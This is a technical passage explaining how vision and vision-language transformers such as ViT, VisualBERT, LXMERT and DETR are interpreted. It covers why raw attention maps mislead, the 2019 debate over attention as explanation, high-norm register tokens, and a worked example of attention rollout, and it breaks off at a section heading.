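# Explaining vision and vision-language transformers beyond raw attention maps, 2020 to 2021

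## How vision transformers work and what an explanation map shows

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a set of vectors and updates each vector with information from the others, an operation called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues applied almost the same network to photographs in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their Vision Transformer, or ViT, matched or beat the convolutional networks (which scan an image with small learned filters) that had dominated image recognition. The largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on the standard ImageNet benchmark. Other transformers take in words and images together, for instance to answer a question about a photograph.

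An explanation map, or heatmap, colours the input according to how much each part mattered to the network's output. A transformer's attention weights, which govern how much each part of the input contributes to each other part, can be displayed as such a map, but on their own they proved an unreliable guide. In response, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traced attention through all the layers of a text model. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, added signals that depend on the class being explained.

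### One image through ViT-Base

Given a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-Base, a model with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear projection maps them to a vector whose length also happens to be 768. The model then adds an extra vector to the front of the sequence, the [CLS] token (for "classification"), which doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. It also adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors, because without one the network would treat the patches as an unordered set. All 197 vectors are called tokens, a term that also covers word pieces and detected image regions.

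Inside a layer, attention comes first. For each token, learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length d (64 in ViT-Base). Queries and keys serve only to set the weights, while the values carry the content. With the queries of all tokens stacked into a matrix Q, and the keys and values into K and V, the computation is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = AV

The product QKᵀ holds one similarity score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Row i of A holds the weights that token i uses to mix the values of all the tokens, including its own. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected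 that large dot products push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish.

ViT-Base computes attention twelve times in parallel in each layer, in twelve heads with separate matrices. It joins the twelve results end to end, which restores the length of 768, and applies one more linear map. Every head has its own 197 by 197 attention matrix, so a single pass through the model produces 144 of them, with about 5.6 million weights in total. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attends in a larger ViT. They found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others attend at or near the patch in question. In the second half of the network, most heads attend widely.

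The output of attention does not replace the token's old vector. The layer adds the two together, and this is the residual connection. A feed-forward block with a residual connection of its own follows:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + FeedForward(LN(z′))

LN stands for LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. ViT normalises before each block, whereas the original transformer did so after each addition. The feed-forward block has two linear layers, which widen the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers and narrow it again, with a nonlinear function, GELU, between them. GELU multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Unlike the older ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero, GELU can output small negative values, and this breaks an assumption behind some explanation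 methods.

Only attention moves information between tokens, since LayerNorm and the feed-forward block work on one token at a time. The attention matrices are therefore a good place to look for a trace of the decision, but they are incomplete. An attention matrix A contains only the weights used to combine the value vectors. It leaves out the contents of those vectors, the information carried by the residual connection, and the feed-forward block's later processing.

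After the twelfth layer, the model uses only the [CLS] vector and discards the 196 patch vectors. A final LayerNorm and a linear layer convert the [CLS] vector into one score per class, or 1,000 scores for ImageNet. Patches can affect these scores only through [CLS], so most explanation methods for ViT start from that token. This design is a convention from text models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch vectors instead works about as well with a suitable learning rate, but a model built that way has no single token from which to start an explanation.

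### Three ways to go beyond one image

In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) aimed to explain three types of transformer and chose one model to represent each. The models differ in which tokens can attend to which, and this determines which parts of a model an explanation must cover.

*VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) has the simplest design. A separate object detector finds regions in the photograph, and each region becomes a token. The region and word tokens form one sequence, which passes through twelve layers of self-attention, meaning attention within a single set of tokens. Each head therefore has one square attention matrix that covers word-word, word-region and region-region pairs. In visual question answering, the model picks one of 3,129 frequent answers. Li and colleagues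 appended a mask token to the question and passed its final vector to the classifier, so the explanation starts from the mask token's row instead of a [CLS] row.

They also inspected VisualBERT's attention heads and found some that link a phrase to the correct region, although nobody had trained the model on such links. According to a footnote, however, a head might count as accurate even if it gives only 10% of its weight to the image, provided most of that 10% falls on the right region. A picture of that head's attention to the image, rescaled to fill the colour range, would hide how little weight the image received.

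*LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) keeps the modalities apart for longer. Nine layers process the words and five layers process 36 detected objects. Five cross-modality layers then connect the two streams, each starting with co-attention, also known as cross-attention. Self-attention relates the elements of one token set, while cross-attention relates those of two different sets (Karim and Wildes, 2023, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*). In LXMERT, the words supply the queries and the objects supply the keys and values, and a second co-attention runs the other way. A 12-token question therefore gives rectangular attention matrices, 12 by 36 in one direction and 36 by 12 in the other. Each cross-modality layer then applies self-attention within each stream, followed by a feed-forward block.

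LXMERT's [CLS] token is in the word stream, so information from the image can reach it only through co-attention, either directly or through another word token that [CLS] then attends to by self-attention. A method that combines only self-attention matrices therefore cannot trace the answer back to the image.

DETR, the third model, detects objects. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), Carion, Massa and colleagues first pass the image through a convolutional network that shrinks it to a grid of features at 1/32 of the original height and width. Each grid position becomes a token, and an encoder relates the tokens by self-attention. A second stack, the decoder, starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. *MDETR* (2021), which builds on DETR, compares them to slots that the model has to fill with detected objects. The encoder and decoder have six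 layers each. *End-to-End Object Detection with Adaptive Clustering Transformer* (2020) describes each decoder layer as having self-attention among the queries, co-attention from the queries to the encoder's output, and a feed-forward block. For each query, the model outputs either a class and a bounding box or "no object".

DETR has no [CLS] token and no single output for the whole image, so each explanation covers one detection and uses the row of the query that produced it. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so an explanation method needs less bookkeeping for DETR than for LXMERT.

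### What a heatmap claims

For ViT, Chefer and colleagues compute a 197 by 197 matrix of scores. They take the row for [CLS], drop that token's score for itself, and arrange the other 196 scores in a 14 by 14 grid, one per patch. They then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph with bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between grid points. This interpolation produces the soft contours in the finished map. Because each patch has only one score, the map does not show which part of a patch is relevant. For text, they skip the interpolation and shade each word piece according to its score.

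In an explanation map, bright patches are supposed to have contributed more than dark ones to the score being explained. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not settled whether a map should cover the whole object or mark only the few places that made the predicted label win. They don't take a side, and aim instead for good results on accepted benchmarks. A map that covers the object neatly will look right to a human viewer, but it may not be faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water.

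Explanation methods also differ in whether their maps depend on the class being explained. If a photograph shows a dog next to a cat and the model gives both classes a high score, a class-specific method produces a different map for each class, while a class-agnostic method produces the same map for both. Raw attention is class-agnostic because the network computes its attention weights before it computes any class score, so the weights are the same whichever class is being explained. A class-specific method needs a quantity that changes with the class, usually the gradient of the class score, which is the rate at which the score changes when some number inside the network changes slightly. However, Chefer and colleagues observed that several methods that start from a chosen class return nearly the same map for every class in practice.

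### Why Grad-CAM does not carry over directly

Researchers already had class-specific maps for convolutional networks. The best known come from *Grad-CAM* (2016), by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs a stack of channels, each a coarse grid that still follows the layout of the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every channel and averages it over each channel, which gives one weight per channel. It then adds up the channels with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

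weight of channel k = average over cells of ∂(class score) / ∂(channel k)

map = max(0, sum over k of weight of channel k × channel k)

Applying the same method to the output of ViT's last layer, with the 196 patch vectors as the cells and their 768 components as the channels, gives a blank map. The classifier uses only the [CLS] vector, so a small change to a patch vector at that point doesn't affect any class score. The gradient is therefore exactly zero for every patch, and so are all the weights. The patch vectors one layer earlier do have gradients, because the last attention step uses them to compute the [CLS] vector.

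Chefer and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM as a baseline for their experiments. The best version they found uses the last layer's attention matrices in place of feature channels. Each of the twelve heads contributes its [CLS] row, without the entry for [CLS] itself, reshaped to 14 by 14, and Grad-CAM weights the heads by their gradients. The result is class-specific, but it uses only one of the twelve layers and ignores how earlier layers changed the patch tokens. In later comparisons, "Grad-CAM" for a transformer often refers to this adaptation, so its scores should not count against the original method on the networks it was designed for.

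Layer-wise relevance propagation, the other large family of methods from the convolutional era, passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. It has its own difficulties with GELU's negative outputs, residual connections, and the multiplication of A by V, where both factors depend on the input.

### How researchers score a map

Nobody can look up the true importance of a patch, so each test substitutes something measurable for it.

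Abnar and Zuidema compared explanation maps with a reference score for each token. To get the scores, they replaced the tokens of a sentence one at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the model's probability for the correct class changed. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the ordering of tokens by reference score with their ordering by the explanation. The correlation is 1 if the orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They also used gradients with respect to the input as a second reference.

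Perturbation tests remove many parts of the input in sequence. In the version that Chefer and colleagues ran on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, they masked between 10% and 90% of an image's pixels in the order given by the map, measured the model's accuracy along the way, and summarised the curve by the area under it (AUC). The order of removal decides how to read the number:

- In positive perturbation the pixels with the highest scores go first. A good map makes accuracy collapse quickly, so a lower AUC is better.
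- In negative perturbation the pixels with the lowest scores go first. A good map leaves accuracy intact for a long time, so a higher AUC is better.

A map that ranked pixels at random would give about the same area in both tests. The map can explain either the class that the model predicts or the true class of the image. Targeting the true class should improve the results of a class-specific method but cannot improve those of a class-agnostic one. For vision-language models, Chefer and colleagues removed whole tokens from one modality at a time, on 10,000 questions from a visual question answering dataset. Accuracy never falls to zero, even with every image token removed, because the model can still guess a reasonable answer from the question alone.

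The remaining test measures how well the map overlaps with a segmentation mask, an outline of the object drawn by people. Chefer and colleagues used 4,276 ImageNet images with such masks. They counted every pixel above the map's mean as part of the object, then reported the share of pixels classified correctly and the intersection over union, which is the area shared by map and mask divided by the total area they cover. They also reported mean average precision, which does not require a threshold. Higher is better for all three. The equivalent test for text checks whether the top-scoring words of a film review lie in the passages that human readers marked as reasons for the verdict. Both tests measure agreement with people, which is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the model relies on what people would point to.

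### The main papers, 2019 to 2021

- 2019: Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*.
- 2019: Elena Voita and colleagues applied relevance propagation to a transformer to find out which attention heads matter, without carrying the scores back to the input.
- August 2019: Li and colleagues released VisualBERT, with words and image regions in one stream.
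- August 2019: Tan and Bansal released LXMERT, with two streams joined by co-attention.
- May 2020: Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout and attention flow, which trace attention through all layers.
- May 2020: Carion and colleagues presented DETR, an encoder-decoder transformer for object detection.
- October 2020: Dosovitskiy and colleagues presented ViT, and used attention rollout for their own pictures of what the model attends to.
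- December 2020: Chefer and colleagues posted Transformer attribution, a class-specific method for self-attention models, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2021.
- March 2021: Chefer and colleagues posted generic attention explainability, which extends to co-attention and encoder-decoder models and appeared at the ICCV conference later that year.

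## Why raw attention maps mislead

To make a raw attention map for ViT-Base, a researcher takes the last layer's attention matrices, averages the twelve heads and displays the [CLS] row as a 14 by 14 grid. This requires no computation beyond the forward pass, and the result often looks sensible. But using the grid to judge which patches mattered to the prediction relies on several assumptions about the network, which fail for different reasons.

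### Deeper tokens are mixtures

Each entry in the last layer's attention map is the weight on a token at some position. By then, the token has passed through eleven layers of attention, each of which could mix in information from every other token. If [CLS] attends strongly to it, the useful content may have come from elsewhere in the image rather than from the patch where the token started.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a text transformer with as many layers and heads as ViT-Base. For each token in each layer, they computed how strongly its vector responds to a small change in each input word, and converted the responses into shares that sum to one. After the first layer, the word at a token's own position had a median share of 30.6%. The median fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last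 two layers, 30% of tokens had a larger share from some other word than from their own.

They could still recover the original word from 93% of the last-layer tokens, using a learned linear map and a nearest-neighbour lookup. So a token can keep a recognisable trace of its own word even when most of its content comes from other words. The content matters more for an explanation map, and a raw map assigns all of it to the token's own position. Abnar and Zuidema, who designed their methods to address this problem, found low correlations between raw attention and their reference scores.

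Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output does not determine its attention weights. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, although the two heatmaps would look very different. In general, with s tokens and value vectors of length d, there are at least s − d − 1 independent ways to change a row of weights without changing the output or the row's sum. ViT-Base has 197 tokens and value vectors of length 64, so it has at least 132.

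The proof is limited because the model's queries and keys produce only one of these sets of weights. Still, part of a raw map may have no effect on the head's output. Brunner and colleagues subtracted that part and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on [SEP], a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but this peak disappears in effective attention.

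### A large weight on a short vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found a simpler fault. They wrote the output of a head for token i as

output(i) = sum over j of α(i,j) × f(x(j))

Here α(i,j) is the attention weight, and f(x(j)) is token j's value vector after the head's final linear map. Token j adds the product of the two to the sum, but a raw attention map shows only α.

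Suppose [CLS] gives patch A a weight of 0.8 and patch B a weight of 0.2. If A's vector has length 0.1 and B's has length 2, then A contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B contributes one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The attention map shows A four times as bright as B, although B's contribution is five times as large.

Kobayashi and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by running BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For [SEP] the correlation was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to receive little from it. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT attends heavily to [SEP] although changing those weights hardly affects its predictions, and had guessed that heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply. The short vectors support that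 guess. BERT also gives frequent words shorter vectors, but its attention weights show no such pattern, so a raw map overstates the contribution of common words. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone.

However, a long vector can have little influence, because another long vector pointing in the opposite direction may cancel it out, or the classifier may ignore its direction. Later decompositions follow the vectors further through the layer.

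### What else the matrix leaves out

Each row of an attention matrix sums to one, no matter how much the attention step changes the token. If a token's vector has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1, the weights describe only how the added vector was formed. For [CLS] in the last layer, the residual connection carries everything the token gathered in the first eleven layers, and none of this appears in that layer's attention map.

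Raw attention maps also omit the feed-forward block, which can strengthen some of a token's content and suppress the rest before the next layer. When Carion and colleagues removed the feed-forward blocks from DETR, its average precision, a standard detection score, fell 2.3 points from a baseline of 40.6. This loss is modest, and it gives little indication of how much the blocks would alter a heatmap.

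Averaging the heads adds another error. Suppose one of twelve heads determines the output and puts a weight of 0.6 on a dog's face, while the other eleven put no weight on the face and 0.1 each on a patch of wall. The averaged map gives the face 0.05 and the wall 0.09. Real models may well be this uneven, since Brunner and colleagues cite two studies in which only a few heads had a relevant effect on the output.

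Heads also have different functions. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, compared ViTs trained by six methods and found heads in all of them that attend to a fixed offset from the current token, such as the patch just above it. They suggest that ViTs need such heads to detect whether two features are side by side, which a convolution does automatically. These heads attend by position, regardless of what the image shows.

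Besides being class-agnostic, raw attention doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Softmax gives only positive weights, so a patch that counts against "dog" can look as bright as one that counts for it. Researchers later measured this fault with a polarity test on visual question answering.

### The dispute over text models

Language researchers had argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions before ViT existed. The three main papers appeared in 2019, and each focused mostly on classifiers in which a recurrent network processes the text word by word in both directions and a single attention layer then combines the resulting vectors.

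Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first condition, they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation with the same range as Spearman's, to compare attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who works with transformers, because it suggests that the problem comes less from attention itself than from the mixing of information between words before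 attention is applied.

To test the second condition, they kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", with the same output. They often found such substitutes, though not for patients whom the model classified as diabetic from their hospital notes. A few telling words seem to determine the prediction in those cases, and moving attention away from them changed it.

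Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer, not how those inputs relate to the original words. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect. But neither removal changed their main recurrent model's decision for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, even though this model typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

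They then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention on more than half of the documents. Ranking by the product of each attention weight and its gradient was often slightly better still, and Chefer and colleagues later used the same product inside transformers. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for simple encoders.

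Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substitute weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation may still be valid even if another one exists.

They proposed four tests:

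- They fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets this hardly mattered: on one of them, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960. A model that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention explains anything, so they dropped both datasets.
- They retrained the same model from eight random starting points. In one dataset, attention for patients without diabetes already varied widely between runs, which makes the large differences found by Jain and Wallace less impressive there.
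- They trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked. On film reviews it reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. However, the weights could not move as far as when Jain and Wallace altered each text separately.
- They gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that sees one word at a time. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's weights and only 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. On a dataset about anaemia, though, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals.

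Both sides' experiments support less than the titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that many different heatmaps can fit the same prediction. That is unsurprising when every word vector already contains much of the surrounding text, and it doesn't prove that the model's own weights were irrelevant. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test, a new network classifies the text using the original model's attention weights, so the good scores show that those weights mark words useful for the task, but not that the original model relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone who wants attention to provide the single faithful explanation.

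None of these experiments covered the multi-layer, multi-head attention of a transformer, which Serrano and Smith list among the things they did not test, so the debate doesn't settle the question for ViT. But if a single recurrent encoder can weaken the link between attention and input words, there is little reason to expect a stronger link after eleven layers of mixing information across tokens.

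Researchers have continued to argue over whether attention can serve as an explanation. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention heatmaps increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention agrees with other importance measures. They concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation even in those tasks. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) nevertheless offers attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation. It sensibly checks this explanation by removing the sentences with the highest weights, which provides evidence that the weights alone do not.

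*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model was told to avoid a certain word. The model's average attention weight on that word in the instruction was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed, so a heatmap would have looked much the same in both cases.

### Reading attention in images, 2020 and 2021

Attention figures in vision papers of this period were mostly illustrations, and later readers often read more into them than the captions supported. Carion and colleagues displayed the attention from chosen points in a photograph in DETR's last encoder layer, and the maps separated individual objects. In the decoder, attention fell mostly on extremities such as heads and legs. Carion and colleagues hypothesised that the encoder had already separated the objects, so the decoder needed only the extremities to find each object's class and borders. They didn't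 test this with an ablation.

*ODAM* (2023) introduces a gradient-based explanation method for object detectors and compares its heatmaps with DETR's attention. For a zebra, the decoder's self-attention highlighted all the extremities at once, so it could not show which of them determined the bottom edge of the box. The encoder's attention also highlighted parts of the background that ODAM's map for the class did not, but this only compares one explanation method with another. The problem with the box is more basic because the same attention weights are used to predict the class and all four box coordinates, so no way of displaying them can separate those outputs.

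For vision-language models, the usual approach was to look for heads that link words to image regions, as Li and colleagues did with VisualBERT. They counted how often the region that received a head's largest attention weight matched the one human annotators had marked for a phrase. They also tested whether heads follow grammatical links, for example by connecting a verb that depends on "man" to the man's region. They presented this work again in *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?* (2020) and reported that some heads handle both kinds of link.

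Such a count can show that a head has found the right region, but not that the model's answer depends on that head. Testing that would require disabling the head and seeing whether the answer changes. *One does not fit all!* (2022) applied a similar count to models that combine several image encoders. The less dominant encoder's heads found the right region more than 10% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the model uses both encoders, but the count alone can't show that.

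The most striking attention maps of the period came from DINO, a method for training ViTs without labels, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron et al., 2021). One copy of a ViT, the student, learns to match the output of another, the teacher, when the two receive different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. After training, the last layer's [CLS] attention outlines objects, and different heads pick out different ones.

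Caron and colleagues measured this by keeping the patches that hold 60% of a head's attention and comparing them with object outlines drawn by people. They scored overlap as intersection over union, multiplied by 100, and reported the best head of each model:

| Small ViT, 16-pixel patches | Overlap with object outlines | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, no labels | 45.9 | 77.0% (with a linear classifier added afterwards) |
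| Trained with labels | 27.3 | 79.8% |
| Random | 22.0 | not reported |

DINO's maps are clearly better outlines, but they reveal little about a classifier's reasons. The network learned to produce them without a classifier or any classes. One could later attach a linear classifier for dog breeds and another for indoor and outdoor scenes, and the attention map for a given photograph would be identical for both, even though the second might depend entirely on the background. The maps show that the network contains information about the layout of objects, but not whether a particular decision uses it. The table also shows that the model with the poorer outlines classifies more accurately, so good outlines don't indicate how well a model classifies.

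Walmer and colleagues found a possible reason why attention maps from supervised models outline objects poorly. In ViTs trained on labels or captions, attention in the middle and late layers turns into sparse repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning, yet the features continue to improve. They suspect that scene parsing is complete by this point and that these layers compute the final decision. If so, a last-layer map from such a model shows attention that no longer corresponds to the image content. Researchers still often assume that a map that outlines objects also explains the model's decision. For example, *Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) cites DINO in support of the view that attention maps give insight into a ViT's decisions.

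### Bright patches in empty background

DINO's clean attention maps turned out to be unusual. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined its successor DINOv2, a ViT trained on labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images. All three had isolated bright spots in their attention maps, often in plain background. The tokens at these spots had vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, these tokens made up 2.37% of the total. They appeared from about layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

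To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The models predicted a token's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. Long tokens held more information about the image as a whole. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% from one ordinary token, 79.1% from one long token and 87.3% from [CLS]. Darcet and colleagues interpret these results to mean that a large ViT learns to recognise patches that add nothing to their neighbours, discards their content, and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

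This extreme form of the mixing problem can seriously mislead someone reading a heatmap. When a patch of sky is bright in the map for an aeroplane, its token may hold a summary of the entire photograph, plane included, so a user could wrongly conclude that the model recognises planes by the sky. The map correctly shows that [CLS] reads from that token, but not where the token's information came from.

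Darcet and colleagues addressed this by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patch tokens then disappeared and the attention maps became smooth. On one benchmark, registers raised the score of an algorithm that finds objects without labels from 35.3 to 55.4 when it used DINOv2's features, but lowered it slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, when it used OpenCLIP's.

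Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the origin of the high-norm tokens in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In one OpenCLIP model, these tokens appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at those positions. The [CLS] token then attends strongly to them. The feed-forward block therefore affects which areas of a raw attention map are bright, even though the map leaves that block out.

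Jiang and colleagues could move the bright spots anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the activity of these neurons to other positions. They could also move the spots to an extra token outside the image, without any retraining. The model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%, although its attention map changed. When they switched the neurons off, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model evidently depends on the stored information, but that information can be stored almost anywhere, so the location of a bright spot may be unrelated to what the picture shows.

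Work from 2026 treats the long tokens as part of how the network computes. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) describes tokens that receive a large share of attention as often reflecting structured computation, and uses registers to guide image generation. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) examines both kinds of token in DINOv2 with sparse autoencoders, which split a vector into many features, most of them inactive at any one time. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) extends the comparison to other architectures. It counts the longest 2% of tokens in each model as outliers. Even a model without artefacts has outliers under this rule, so the count alone can't show that a model needs registers.

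Registers make attention maps cleaner, but not necessarily more faithful. [CLS] can attend to a register, and because the register has no place in the image grid, the map omits that attention. The missing part may be large. In DINOv2, Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on the added register alone and reached 84.5% on ImageNet, against 85.6% for [CLS] and 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image. One also can't simply assign the register's share of attention to the patches its information came from. *YARD* (2026), which uses registers to reduce false statements by vision-language models, notes that registers keep the rough meaning of an image but have no stable correspondence to individual patches.

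## Attention rollout: multiplying attention across layers

A raw attention map does not account for the mixing of content between tokens. Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout, the simpler of their two methods, to correct for this. It traces each token's content back through the earlier layers and divides the credit among the input tokens it came from. Like a raw map, it needs only the attention weights from one forward pass.

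### The algorithm

For ViT-Base, the steps are:

1. In each layer, average the twelve heads' attention matrices into one 197 by 197 matrix W.
2. Form A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Multiply the twelve results, with the last layer on the left: R = A₁₂ A₁₁ ⋯ A₁.
4. Take the [CLS] row of R, reshape its 196 patch scores to the 14 by 14 grid and enlarge it.

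The identity matrix represents the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write the attention step as V + WV = (W + I)V, where V holds the token vectors and W holds the attention weights. Each row of W + I sums to two, so they halve the matrix. Chefer and colleagues omit the halving. Over twelve layers, this multiplies every score by 2¹², or 4,096, but the map looks the same once its colours are rescaled.

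Every row of R sums to one, so the [CLS] row gives each input token a share of the credit. A path starts at [CLS] in the top layer and, at each layer down to the input, either stays at the same token or moves to another. Abnar and Zuidema treat each weight as the proportion of information passed along that step. They multiply the weights along each path, then add the products for all paths that end at the same input token to get its share. ViT-Base has 197¹¹ (about 1.7 × 10²⁵) paths from [CLS] to any given patch. Matrix multiplication computes the sum without listing the paths, and computing the [CLS] row alone takes fewer than half a million multiplications.

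### A network with three tokens

An example model has two layers, one head and three tokens: [CLS], patch A and patch B. Its layer 1 weights are below. The zeros are rounded, since softmax never gives an exact zero.

| Token | Attention to [CLS], A, B | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| A | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| B | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 0.05, 0.95 |

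In layer 2 only the [CLS] row matters. Its attention weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which become 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05 after mixing. A raw map of layer 2 would show A eight times as bright as B, at 0.8 to 0.1. Rollout gives

[CLS] = 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33

A = 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.4075

B = 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.2625

A still gets more credit than B, but only by about three to two, because A already contained a good deal of information from B when [CLS] attended to it in layer 2. The path from [CLS] through A to B contributes 0.16, more than the other two paths to B combined. A third of the credit goes to the initial [CLS] vector, which is the same for every image, and the final map omits that share.

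### Where the assumptions fail

The product would describe the network exactly if every layer only averaged its tokens with these weights. Real layers do much more, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, calls rollout empirically motivated but not theoretically justified.

Rollout treats mixing as linear. It skips LayerNorm and the feed-forward block, so it misses any change they make to a token's content. Suppose the feed-forward block in layer 1 removes whatever A took from B. The path through A then carries nothing from B, but rollout still credits B with 0.16. Rollout also takes the attention weights as given, so a patch gets no credit for changing the queries and keys in a way that redirects attention to another patch.

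The equal weight on the residual connection is a convention, and the ranking can depend on it. If attention supplies a fraction *a* of each layer's output instead of half, A in the example scores 1.4*a* − 1.17*a*² and B scores 0.3*a* + 0.45*a*². At *a* = 0.1, A's score is almost four times B's. B scores higher than A once *a* exceeds about 0.68, and with no residual connection (*a* = 1), B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.23. In a trained network, the true fraction depends on the lengths of the vectors and differs between layers and tokens.

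Half may be too little weight for the residual connection. After twelve layers, the residual path alone would carry only 0.5¹², or about 0.0002, of a token's original content. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues found that the word at a token's own position still had a median share of 10.7% after layer 12. The residual path alone would need a share of about 0.83 per layer to carry that much. The comparison is rough because they measured sensitivity to small changes, and because tokens also attend to themselves.

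Rollout averages the heads in each layer, which can hide the head that matters, just as in a raw map. The error carries into later layers because every later multiplication builds on the averaged matrix. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity, and they point out that following a single head upward requires accounting for how the feed-forward block mixes the heads' outputs.

Like raw attention, rollout ignores the value vectors, so a large attention weight counts in full even when the vector it multiplies is short. Rollout also adds up paths whose vectors cancel out in the network. Chefer and colleagues object that this can give a token a high score when its contributions should have cancelled.

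### One map for every class

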